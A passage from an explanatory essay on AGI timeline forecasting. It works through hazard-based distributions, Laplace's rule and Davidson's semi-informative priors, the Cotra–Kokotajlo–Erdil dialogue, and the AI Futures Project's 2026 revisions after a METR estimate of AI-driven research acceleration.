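This curve is hyperbolic and falls much more slowly than an exponential. Its median is 1/*k*, and its 90th percentile is nine times that. The event is certain to happen eventually, but the mean wait is infinite because the area under the curve grows without limit. After *t* years without the event, the median further wait is 1/*k* + *t*, so each uneventful year adds a year to it. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for the chance that something will happen on the next trial, has the same pattern when every trial so far has failed.

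### What the shape of the tail assumes

Ord's forecast has a median of 12 years and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years. It is a good test for three common kinds of distribution, each given a median of 12 years here. The lognormal's second parameter sets its width and is chosen here to match Ord's 10th percentile of 3 years.

| Distribution | 10th percentile | 90th percentile | Mean | Chance of waiting over 100 years | Median further wait after 12 years |
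|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.8 years | 40 years | 17 years | 0.3% | 12 years |
| Lognormal | 3 years | 48 years | 22 years | 2.5% | 13 years |
| Hyperbolic | 1.3 years | 108 years | Infinite | 11% | 24 years |

The exponential distribution assumes that the hazard is known and stays constant over time. NIST recommends it for components in the long middle part of their working lives, when early faults and wear are not a concern, and for events like the clicks of a Geiger counter. A constant hazard suits AI poorly, since the computing power and the number of people devoted to it have both changed enormously. For hazards that change, NIST suggests using a different constant hazard for each short period and joining the pieces. The yearly hazards calculated above from Kokotajlo's forecast are a crude version of this.

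In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. A wait of less than half the median is therefore as likely as a wait of more than twice the median. If the median is 12 years, a wait under 6 years is as likely as one over 24. This shape arises when many independent uncertainties multiply, such as how much work remains and how fast people can do it. The hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then slowly declines, which is reasonable for a project that can't finish tomorrow but may be harder than it looks.

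The hyperbolic distribution assumes that the hazard is constant but unknown, and might be close to zero. Mathematicians call a distribution heavy-tailed if its survival function eventually falls more slowly than any exponential. The lognormal and hyperbolic distributions are both heavy-tailed by this definition, but the hyperbolic tail is far heavier.

None of the three distributions matches Ord's forecast at both the early and late ends. The lognormal gives a 21% chance of arrival within five years, close to Ord's one in five or so, but its 90th percentile is 48 years, less than half of Ord's 100. The hyperbolic distribution comes close to Ord's 100 years but puts too much probability on the next year or two. Ord seems to have in mind something like a project that still needs real work and has a substantial chance of being much harder than anyone thinks.

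Forecasters often add that chance by hand. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* keeps some probability on dates after 2045 partly because of "a residual uncertainty that maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything". In August 2026, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project made a similar correction to the forecast from his team's model, which gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which nearly doubled the chance of a wait beyond 2035.

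Such corrections are a matter of judgement, and waiting a few years will do little to test them. The exponential in the table gives a 25% chance of arrival within five years, the lognormal 21% and the hyperbolic 29%. If someone began by thinking the three equally likely, five years without the event would only shift their probabilities to 33%, 35% and 31%.

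## How different priors lead to different dates

Forecasters with different priors can get very different dates from the same evidence. The simplest case uses only the fact that people have tried for decades to build AGI without success. Researchers usually date the effort from a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, so by the end of 2020 it had failed for 64 years. Depending on the prior, those 64 years can lead to a median date of 2085 or 3083.

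### Laplace's rule of succession

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed beforehand that every chance between 0 and 1 was equally probable. The same method works for AGI if each year of research is a trial and building AGI is a success.

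Let *p* be the unknown chance of success in any one year. The probability of *n* failures in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Averaging over all values of *p* gives

∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)ⁿ d*p* = 1/(*n* + 1).

By the same calculation, the probability of *n* + 1 failures in a row is 1/(*n* + 2). Dividing this by 1/(*n* + 1) gives the chance that next year fails too, for someone who has already seen *n* failures:

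(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 64 failures, the chance of another is 65/66, and the chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 0.80.

The rule therefore gives a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Tom Davidson (2021), in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, does this calculation and then rejects the prior behind it. With *n* = 0, the rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of AI research and a 91% chance within ten years. The ten-year figure falls to 83% if a trial lasts two years and rises to 99% if it lasts a month, because the rule gives the first trial a 50% chance however short it is.

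A commenter on *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)*, a forum post introducing the work, defended Laplace's rule on the grounds that the Dartmouth participants were very optimistic and that the length of a trial eventually stops mattering. The chance of AGI by 2036 is indeed still 20% if each trial is a month. Davidson replied that trial length stops mattering only once the rule already gives a high probability that AGI would have arrived. In 1956, the rule would have given only a 1/65 chance of reaching 2021 without AGI. He thought the optimism at Dartmouth was some reason for a higher starting probability, but that 50% was still too high. Even among his best examples of rapid technological progress, the average wait was more than 50 years, and that list left out the projects that failed.

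### The choices behind the rule

Davidson treats Laplace's rule as one member of a family of priors and lets the forecaster change four inputs. The most important is the first-trial probability, the chance of success on the first trial. If we write this probability as 1/*X*, Laplace's rule has *X* = 2.

The forecaster must also decide how quickly failures should lower the estimate. Davidson measures this in "virtual successes", imaginary successes that go into the record before the first real trial, along with enough imaginary failures to produce the chosen first-trial probability. Laplace's rule amounts to one virtual success and one virtual failure. In general, *v* virtual successes and a first-trial probability of 1/*X* make *vX* imaginary observations in all. After *n* real failures, the share of successes, which is also the chance that the next trial succeeds, is

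*v*/(*vX* + *n*) = 1/(*X* + *n*/*v*).

Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years of work then fail to produce AGI. The chance for the next year falls to 1/150 with one virtual success, to 1/600 with a tenth of a virtual success, and only to 1/105 with ten. Davidson finds the drop to 1/600 far too large, since 50 failures are not very surprising when the initial chance is only 1/100 a year. He prefers to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes. For a first-trial probability of 1/100, using 0.5 instead of 1 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 6.4%, and for 1/1000 it makes almost no difference.

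The estimate also depends on the year in which counting starts. That could be 1956, or around 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain first became affordable for a very large project, or even 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate their work since then. With a first-trial probability of 1/100, starting in 2000 gives a 12% chance by 2036, and starting in 5000 BC gives 0.2%. But the 5000 BC start counts a year in the Bronze Age the same as a year of modern research. If years are instead weighted in proportion to technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 count as about 139 modern years, and the chance by 2036 is 5%.

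The last input is the definition of a trial. A trial need not be a year, and changing the definition matters a good deal.

### One virtual success

The mathematics is simplest with yearly trials and one virtual success. The prior density of *p* is then proportional to (1 − *p*) to the power *X* − 2, which is flat when *X* = 2 and favours small values of *p* when *X* is larger. After *n* failures the next trial succeeds with probability 1/(*X* + *n*) and fails with probability (*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*). The chance that the next *m* trials all fail is

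(*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n*) × (*X* + *n*)/(*X* + *n* + 1) × … × (*X* + *n* + *m* − 2)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

Each denominator cancels the numerator after it, leaving

(*X* + *n* − 1)/(*X* + *n* + *m* − 1).

This chance falls to one half when *m* = *X* + *n* − 1, which is the median further wait. For a forecast from the end of 2020 to the end of 2036, *n* is 64 and *m* is 16. The last column assumes that AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026.

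| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036, seen from 2020 | Median further wait | Median date, seen from 2020 | Median date, seen from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 20% | 65 years | 2085 | 2097 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 163 years | 2183 | 2195 |
| 1/300 | 4% | 363 years | 2383 | 2395 |
| 1/1000 | 1.5% | 1,063 years | 3083 | 3095 |

The survival curve is the hyperbolic one described earlier, so every year of failure adds a year to the median remaining wait. That wait also starts a year later, so the median date becomes two years later. Six years of failure therefore make every date in the table 12 years later.

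Years of failure lower a high first-trial probability much more than a low one. Over 64 years, the chance that Laplace's rule gives for the coming year falls from 1/2 to 1/66, while a chance of 1/1000 falls only to 1/1064. Someone who starts with the bottom row's probability expects to wait a thousand years mainly because they would have expected the same in 1956. Davidson concludes that a long record of failure is a poor reason to think AGI is very unlikely soon. Even if Laplace's rule starts in 5000 BC, with the early years weighted as above, the chance by 2036 is still 5% to 7%. Anyone who gets 1% from this method must have assumed that AGI was extremely hard before counting any failures.

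### Reference classes

Davidson bases the first-trial probability on reference classes, sets of past cases similar enough to AGI to suggest how long such things take. One class is ambitious technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build. He lists 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years. Because this list leaves out the failures, he offers both an optimistic and a conservative reading. Another class is technology that transformed work and society, which has appeared perhaps twice in history. He also uses notable mathematical conjectures, because AI Impacts had found that an unsolved one has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in the next year.

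The last two columns below apply the formula above to these probabilities, as of the end of 2020.

| Reference class | First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology, optimistic reading | 1/50 | 12% | 2133 |
| Technology that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | After 2213 |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | 1/170 | 6% | 2253 |
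| Ambitious technology, conservative reading | 1/300 | 4% | 2383 |
| Ambitious technology, lower limit | Above 1/3000 | Above 0.5% | Before 5083 |

The answer therefore depends largely on the choice of reference class. AGI belongs to all of these classes, and the mathematics doesn't determine which matters most. Philosophers call this the reference class problem, and it affects any probability based on past cases. Davidson's reviewers suggested further classes, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and turning lead into gold, which would lower the first-trial probability. The classes are also vaguely defined, so people can disagree about which technologies were "ambitious" and which fields were "serious".

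Davidson calls all his arguments for the first-trial probability fairly weak and gives the most weight to the class of ambitious technologies. His favoured range is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central value, and he thinks someone could reasonably differ by a factor of three or more. He argues that several weak comparisons together can rule out the extremes. He doubts values above 1/100 because giving similarly high probabilities to ten other technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 would predict far more upheaval than anyone should expect. A better test of the method, which Davidson suggests but did not carry out, would be to apply it to technologies that people in 1920 thought would be important and count how many arrived.

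The formula may also count the same evidence twice. The commenter who defended Laplace's rule asked how anyone knows that AGI is "highly ambitious", except from the failure of 65 years of research to produce it. The first-trial probability would then already reflect the failures, and the formula would lower it for them again. Davidson answered that a machine able to automate nearly all labour would have looked highly ambitious in 1956 too, but he granted that knowing about the failures might have made his range too conservative. If a first-trial probability of 1/300 already included all 64 failures up to 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 would be 16/315, or 5.1%, instead of 4.2%. For 1/100 it would be 14% instead of 9%.

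### Counting research and computing power

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people were working on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tries a trial defined as a 1% increase in the total number of years that researchers have spent on AI. He assumes that yearly trials suit a typical field, where the number of researchers grows by about 4.3% a year. AI research seemed to be growing by about 11% a year, roughly two and a half times as fast. The 64 years before 2021 then count as about 160 ordinary years of research, and the 16 years after as about 40. With *X* = 300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

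1 − (300 + 160 − 1)/(300 + 160 + 40 − 1) = 1 − 459/499 ≈ 8%.

This is about twice the 4% from using calendar years as trials. The extra failures before 2021 lower the chance of success in each trial, but the extra trials after 2020 more than make up for it.

He also defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computation with research, he uses a well-known image-recognition test. Better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled. He rounds this to five doublings of computation for one doubling of research. A typical field takes about 16 years to double its total research, so each doubling of computation counts as about 3.3 years of research in a typical field.

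Davidson estimates that computation grew from what $1 would buy in 1956 to what OpenAI used for its language model GPT-3 in 2020. That is about 59 doublings, which count as 195 ordinary years of failure. He assumes computing will be 100 times cheaper by 2036. If the largest project then spends $100 million on computation, there will have been another 11 doublings, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 7%. If it spends $100 billion, there will have been 21, and the chance is about 12%. Davidson meant the $100 million as a conservative figure for 2036, but in 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than that.

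Davidson's central estimate for this kind of trial is higher still, at 15%, because he gives half the weight to versions that start counting failures much later. In one version, nobody had a serious chance of building AGI until a project used as much computation as a human brain performs in two weeks. GPT-3 used only about 300 times that amount, so there had been few real failures to count.

To reach an overall figure, Davidson gives 30% of the initial weight to each definition of a trial and 10% to AGI being impossible. He then updates these weights by Bayes' rule, which reduces the weight of priors that made AGI by 2020 seem likely. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. Other inputs he finds plausible give between 1% and 18% by 2036. Epoch AI's explanatory article *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) reports that the chance reaches 10%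 by about 2044. The median date is after 2100.

If a prior gives some weight to AGI being impossible, being more optimistic in 1956 can lead to a lower forecast in 2020. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance that AGI is impossible and otherwise uses a first-trial probability of 1/10. If AGI is possible, this prior gives only a 12% chance of going 64 years without it. Those 64 years of failure therefore raise the probability that AGI is impossible to 67%, and the overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.9%. With a more cautious first-trial probability of 1/50, the probability that AGI is impossible rises only to 37%, and the overall chance of AGI by 2036 is 7.9%.

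### Whether there was a first trial

It is strange to say that AI research had the same unknown chance of success in 1957 as in 2020, since the first researchers had almost no computing power and few useful ideas. Inventors in ancient Greece could not have made an electric light bulb however hard they tried, because they lacked the things it depends on. If AGI is similar, the chance of success was close to zero for decades before it began to rise, and "the first trial" is not a real event with a probability of its own.

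The input's name is misleading, but its meaning is clearer when there is one virtual success. The forecaster's median estimate, at the start, of how long the work would take is then *X* − 1 years. Choosing 1/300 means saying that in 1956 there was an even chance that AGI would take more than 299 years, or equivalently a 25% chance that it would come within a century. A forecaster can consider those statements without imagining what anyone could have built in 1957. The length of a trial also stops mattering, because 299 years is the same as 3,588 months.

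The assumption of a constant chance is harder to defend, so Davidson also tries models in which AGI needs several separate achievements. Success in the early years is then very unlikely, because all of them would have to come within a few years. He keeps the chance of AGI in the first century at 25% and finds that the chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% to 5.4% if AGI needs two achievements, and to 6.9% if it needs 100. Early failures are weaker evidence that AGI is difficult when success was so unlikely anyway.

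But these models assume that nobody knows how many achievements are still missing. If three independent achievements were known to be missing in 2020, and Laplace's rule gave each a 20% chance by 2036, the chance of getting all three by then would be 0.2³, or 0.8%. The chance would be the same even if AI researchers had already managed 997 others, because when achievements are independent, managing one is no evidence of how hard another is. A forecaster therefore needs some view of how far AI has come, which this method leaves out.

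### What elapsed time can still show in 2026

Davidson asks what someone should believe in 2021 if they had been in isolation since 1956 and had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that AGI did not exist yet. He lists as a weakness that this method ignores visible progress, and he offers the result as a starting point that other evidence should change. In 2021 he thought that evidence might well lower the near-term chances. If someone ruled out AGI before the end of 2025 because existing systems were too far from it, the central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%.

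By late 2026, visible progress had made most forecasts much earlier. Even Laplace's rule, the most optimistic of the four priors in the first table, gives a median of 2097, decades later than the central date of any forecaster compared at the start. Almost all of the difference between these priors and the forecasts of Patel or the LEAP experts must therefore come from evidence other than elapsed time.

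The priors can still show how strong that evidence has to be. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. To update them with Bayes' rule, we multiply them by how many times as likely the evidence is if the event happens as if it doesn't. With a first-trial probability of 1/300 and no AGI by the end of 2026, the odds of AGI by 2036 are 10 to 369. If everything else known about AI is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI comes by 2036 as in one where it doesn't, the odds become 200 to 369, a probability of 35%. The factor of 20 is only an illustration, as is the factor of 200 used below.

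| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI by 2036 from elapsed time alone | With evidence 20 times likelier if AGI comes by then | With evidence 200 times likelier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 12% | 74% | 97% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% | 54% | 92% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% | 35% | 84% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% | 16% | 65% |

Given evidence as strong as in the middle column, people with different priors would disagree about whether AGI is more likely than not by 2036. Only much stronger evidence would make them all think it is. The LEAP experts' answers implied about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, elapsed time alone gives 6%, so reaching 40% requires evidence about ten times as likely if AGI arrives by 2050 as if it doesn't.

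If the prior in this calculation already uses the growth of computing power, forecasters can't count that growth again as evidence of progress. They may also disagree about the factor, because it depends on what they think a world on the way to AGI would look like.

### Whether two different priors can both be rational

The people in each row of these tables have the same evidence and have made no arithmetic mistakes. According to a view called uniqueness, at most one of them is fully rational, because any body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in a claim. Permissivism is the view that the same evidence sometimes allows more than one. Many Bayesians are strong permissivists, who require only that a person's probabilities obey the rules of probability and change by Bayes' rule, and everyone in these tables meets that standard.

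Roger White argues for uniqueness in *Epistemic Permissiveness* (2005). Suppose the evidence in a trial allows a rational juror to believe either that the defendant is guilty or that he is innocent. Then studying the evidence seems no better than taking a pill that produces one of the two beliefs at random. Likewise, if 1/100 and 1/1000 are equally reasonable for AGI, it is hard to see why a forecaster should study reference classes instead of tossing a coin.

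Miriam Schoenfield gives a permissivist answer in *Permission to Believe* (2014). People have different standards for weighing evidence, and each person thinks their own are a good guide to the truth. That gives them a reason to apply those standards rather than take a pill that would give them a belief at random. A forecaster who thinks technological history is the best guide to AGI can therefore keep using it while accepting that a colleague who looks to mathematics is also rational. The weak point is the forecaster's trust in their own standards, because once they accept that the colleague's are just as rational, it is less clear why their own should be the better guide.

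Anyone who accepts Uniqueness faces the difficulty of saying what the one right prior is. An old proposal is to treat all possibilities equally when there is no reason to favour any of them. Laplace did this with the values of *p*, but treating all yearly chances equally gives different forecasts from treating all monthly chances equally. The Jeffreys prior, another standard way for statisticians to express ignorance, amounts to half a virtual success and half a virtual failure. As of 2020, it gives an 11% chance of AGI by 2036, while Laplace's prior gives 20%. After working through such cases, Davidson came to distrust priors based on simplicity or symmetry, and he recommends using reference classes wherever possible.

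Uniqueness could be true even if nobody can find the right prior. A forecaster who believes this can spread their probability over several candidates. Someone who began with equal weight on 1/100 and 1/1000 would have moved to weights of 39% and 61% by the end of 2020, and would give an overall chance of 4.4% by 2036. The starting weights are themselves a prior, though, and another forecaster might choose different ones.

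Moderate permissivism seems the most plausible view here. Evidence about other technologies makes some priors unreasonable, such as a 50% chance of success in the first year, but leaves a range of reasonable ones. Davidson thinks it would be hard to justify a first-trial probability above 1/50 or below 1/3000. Within those limits, the median date as of 2020 still ranges from 2133 to 5083.

Elapsed time is extremely slow to reconcile people who start with different priors, although Bayesians who allow such differences often say that shared evidence will eventually bring people together. At the end of 2020, the chance of AGI in the coming year was 16 times higher with a first-trial probability of 1/2 than with 1/1000. The ratio would not fall to two until 2952, after 996 years of failure. The median dates would always be 998 years apart, because each moves two years later for every year of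 failure.

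## How the choice of model moves the date

Forecasts based only on elapsed time can differ by centuries, so most forecasters rely more on trends in computing power, benchmark scores and how much AI helps its own developers. But they can get a date from a trend only by combining it with a model of how far the trend has to go and whether it will speed up, so people looking at the same graphs can reach very different dates.

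### Four, thirteen and forty years

The 2023 forecasts for replacing 99% of fully remote jobs come from Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil's *AI Timelines* (2023), a three-hour written dialogue. Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, gave a median of 4 years. Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, gave 13, and Erdil, then at Epoch, gave 40.

Kokotajlo and Cotra used the same kind of model. It estimates how much computation a developer would need to train an AGI and when the developer could afford that much. In the model, better algorithms reduce the amount needed. Cotra had built an influential version in 2020, which estimated the requirement mainly by comparison with the human brain and gave a median of 2050. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that machines don't have to use computation the way brains do, so the brain is a poor guide to how much a machine would need.

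The largest error found since then was in the forecast of algorithmic progress. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year when the real figure was about 200%. If the computation used in training grows 3.6-fold a year, the recent rate, a millionfold improvement in computation and algorithms combined takes 9 years with algorithms improving 30% a year, but less than 6 at 200%.

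By 2023 Cotra also relied less on comparisons with the brain, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the computation needed was still lower than hers by a few factors of ten. How far that gap moves the date depends on how fast computation and algorithms improve. A thousandfold difference moves it by 3 years if together they improve tenfold a year, and by 10 years if they improve only twofold a year. Both forecasters expected growth to be fast for a few years, while companies could spend more on existing chips, and slower once they had to wait for new chip factories. Kokotajlo thought AGI would probably come before the slowdown. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI could replace the remote jobs within the 3 or 4 years before a single training run cost tens of billions of dollars. She found it hard to argue about whether the chance was 25% or 50%, because one modest piece of evidence could account for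 the difference.

They also disagreed about how much work it takes to turn an impressive system into a useful one. Cotra had expected the AI products of 2023 to appear in 2021. She noted that AI was still much worse than humans at learning new skills from a few examples and sometimes failed badly on unusual inputs. She thought developers could get around such weaknesses, but only with bigger models or more tinkering. Kokotajlo admitted he had underestimated the delays, but expected AI companies to use rough tools internally long before the public had polished ones.

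Erdil and Cotra allowed for unforeseen delays by multiplying their estimates, while Kokotajlo thought adding about three years was closer to right. The two methods differ most for long forecasts. Doubling turns 2 years into 4 and 20 into 40, while adding three gives 5 and 23. Kokotajlo reasoned that people underestimate delays when they imagine a plan step by step. Someone extending a graph of past progress has already included the usual delays, because those delays slowed past progress too. That is a good reason not to double every forecast, but it assumes that growth in the quantity on the graph is enough to bring about the event.

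### Trusting a model halfway

Erdil's main doubt was about that assumption. He said he would have agreed with Cotra if he had fully accepted the compute-based models. But he gave only a 50% chance that, looking back after 30 years, he would find that one such model, built by Tom Davidson, had captured all or most of what mattered. If it hadn't, he saw no other clear path to AGI and expected a much longer wait.

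We can work out roughly how long. This is an illustration, because Erdil gave only some of the numbers. Let *F*ₘ(*t*) be the chance of arrival within *t* years if the models are right, and *F*ₒ(*t*) the chance if they are wrong. With equal weight on each, a median of 40 years means

0.5 × *F*ₘ(40) + 0.5 × *F*ₒ(40) = 0.5,

so the two chances must add up to 1. If *F*ₘ has Cotra's median of 13 years and a constant hazard, then *F*ₘ(40) is 1 − 2^(−40/13), or 88%. That leaves 12% for *F*ₒ(40). Erdil also gave a one in three chance of a wait longer than 75 years and a one in five chance of a wait longer than 175, which fix two more points.

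| Years from 2023 | Erdil's overall chance of arrival | Chance if compute-based models are right | Implied chance if they are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 75 | 67% | 98% | 35% |
| 175 | 80% | Almost 100% | 60% |

Linear interpolation between the points in the last column gives a median of about 135 years if the models are wrong. Erdil's overall median of 40 years is therefore not typical of either case. Nearly all of the probability falls before 40 years if the models are right, but very little does if they are wrong, so the overall median is very sensitive to how much he trusts the models. At 60% trust it would be 28 years, and at 40% it would be 53.

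Cotra thought 50% was too low. In her view, someone with no evidence might have been evenly split between "AI becomes more interesting as computing power grows" and "AI stays uninteresting until someone has a deep insight", but the record so far strongly favoured the first. Erdil replied that he expected more computing power to make AI more interesting even if it could never lead to AGI. If he was right, impressive new systems were only weak evidence about which of his two cases was true. He also thought it plausible that everyone was missing something important, though any particular thing he could name was unlikely to be it.

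### How the three would have updated

Kokotajlo then described a hypothetical sequence of events, a year faster than his median forecast, that ended in superintelligence in late 2026. After every stage, each participant estimated the chance of AGI by 2027.

| Stage reached | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start, late 2023 | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| Late 2024: a popular AI assistant works unsupervised | 65% | 37% | 12% |
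| Late 2025: AI roughly doubles the productivity of researchers at AI companies | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| Early 2026: AI does almost all AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |

Converting the percentages to odds shows how much the evidence would have changed each person's forecast. Between the start and late 2025, Kokotajlo's odds rise 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold, so their answers for late 2025 differ mostly because they started from different odds. At the last stage, Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds only double, while Erdil's rise 44-fold. Erdil took this stage to mean that AI could do nearly everything needed to run an AI company, which he thought would already be AGI. If AI could do only the research, he might not have changed his forecast at all.

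Real events changed Cotra's and Kokotajlo's forecasts by different amounts. More than a year after the dialogue, Cotra wrote that AI was improving about twice as fast as she had expected at programming tasks that take a person up to a few hours, and her dates had become much earlier. She had also expected AI assistants that could book flights and do her shopping, and said her dates would have matched Kokotajlo's if those had arrived. Kokotajlo hardly counted their absence as evidence, because he had never expected useful assistants until a year or two before superintelligence.

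Erdil shortened his median estimate from 40 years to 30. The growth in AI companies' revenue and the progress in reasoning had surprised him, but he thought AI's ability to stay coherent through long tasks had improved only about as fast as he expected. Someone who thinks reasoning is the main obstacle would have shortened their estimate much more in response to the same evidence.

### A model in which AI speeds up its own development

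Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a computer model to put numbers on this kind of reasoning. The original version starts from the coding time horizon, a measure by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The model links it to "effective compute", the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecaster chooses the time horizon at which an AI would count as an Automated Coder, and the model estimates when developers will have enough effective compute to reach it. In the model, AI takes over more of the research that improves the algorithms along the way.

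The predicted date depends partly on how the model is built. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes a shift of roughly three to five years, compared with the group's April 2025 model, to improvements in the modelling.

A forecast's date depends heavily on whether it assumes that each doubling of the time horizon takes less time than the last. Suppose AI can now do one-hour tasks and an Automated Coder must do tasks that take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Getting there takes about 11 doublings. If each takes 4 months, the total is 44 months. If the first takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the total is about 27 months. The second trend also passes every finite task length within 40 months, because 4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … adds up to 40. It therefore gives a date even to someone who thinks no finite time horizon would be enough for an Automated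 Coder, while the first trend never does.

Automated research adds a further acceleration. Measure the remaining distance to some milestone in years of progress at the old pace, *R*, and suppose the pace doubles whenever AI has advanced by another *d* of those years. The time needed is then

(*d* / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−*R*/*d*)).

| How the pace changes | Time needed if *R* is 10 years | Time needed if *R* is 20 years |
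|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 10 years | 20 years |
| Doubles with every 5 years' worth of progress | 5.4 years | 6.8 years |
| Doubles with every 2 years' worth of progress | 2.8 years | 2.9 years |

If two forecasters disagree about whether the milestone is 10 or 20 years' work away, their predicted dates differ by 10 years without feedback but only about a month with strong feedback. The strength of the feedback then matters far more than the amount of work left, and forecasters can't simply estimate it from a graph of past progress, because AI contributed little to most of that progress.

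Better AI supplies more research labour, but this feedback could still be weak if each further improvement is harder to find. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, therefore separates the claim that AI will soon automate AI research from the claim that progress will then keep accelerating even if computing power stays fixed. A forecaster can accept the first claim and reject the second.

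### The revisions of April and August 2026

The AI Futures forecasters have revised their dates repeatedly in 2026. These are their medians for the Automated Coder:

| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues used a new version of METR's measurements and results from newer AI models. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, which shortens the 11 doublings above from about 60 months to 44. He also lowered the required time horizon, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. That removes about 1.6 doublings, or 6 months. He made this second change because he found Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 so impressive, so it came from his judgement of what an Automated Coder needs.

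By August the group had found two more ways to estimate that threshold, one using AI companies' revenue and the other using "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* includes a simple version of the uplift method with only three inputs. If the uplift is now *u*, an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of *U*, and the quantity "uplift minus one" doubles every *D* months, the wait in months is

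*D* × log₂((*U* − 1)/(*u* − 1)).

Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder and a doubling time of 5 months. The ratio is 19, or about 4.2 doublings, which gives a wait of 21 months and a date of May 2028. The table below changes one or two inputs at a time, using other figures from the August update.

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Date of Automated Coder |
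|---|---|
| None | May 2028 |
| Present uplift of 1.04, which he treated as about the lowest plausible | Spring 2030 |
| Present uplift of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic staff | September 2027 |
| Present uplift of 4 and a doubling time of 3.6 months | June 2027 |
| Automated Coder at an uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |

In this model, the date depends little on the threshold but heavily on the present uplift, even though the uplift is a fact about today. METR had measured an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2 and warned that this was probably too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. The survey of Anthropic staff probably gave too high a figure. Kokotajlo chose 2 as a compromise between them.

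The forecasters found it somewhat encouraging that all three methods gave similar dates. But each method sets the same threshold in the same model, so the agreement doesn't test the rest of the model. The forecasters who used the model also disagreed widely about how late the Automated Coder might arrive. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, Halstead's was January 2050 and Lifland's was October 2070.

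### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

Less than three months later, new evidence surprised all of them. A small METR team had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team compared progress since October 2025 with progress since March 2024, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The team guessed AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

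Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI was progressing 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. (Taking 80% of the increase in the measured pace gives about the same figure, since 1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.) In August, even Kokotajlo, whose distribution was the most aggressive of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. The group had judged in August that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, but on this measure events were now five months ahead of the scenario.

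If a model gave a result less than a 4% chance and it happened, people should trust the model less. Suppose someone was 80% confident in the model and thought there was a 20% chance of an acceleration this large if the model was wrong. Since 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.032 and 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, their confidence should fall to 0.032 / (0.032 + 0.04), or about 44%. The 20% chance of such an acceleration is invented, and a real figure would be hard to estimate because forecasters rarely know what to expect if their model is wrong.

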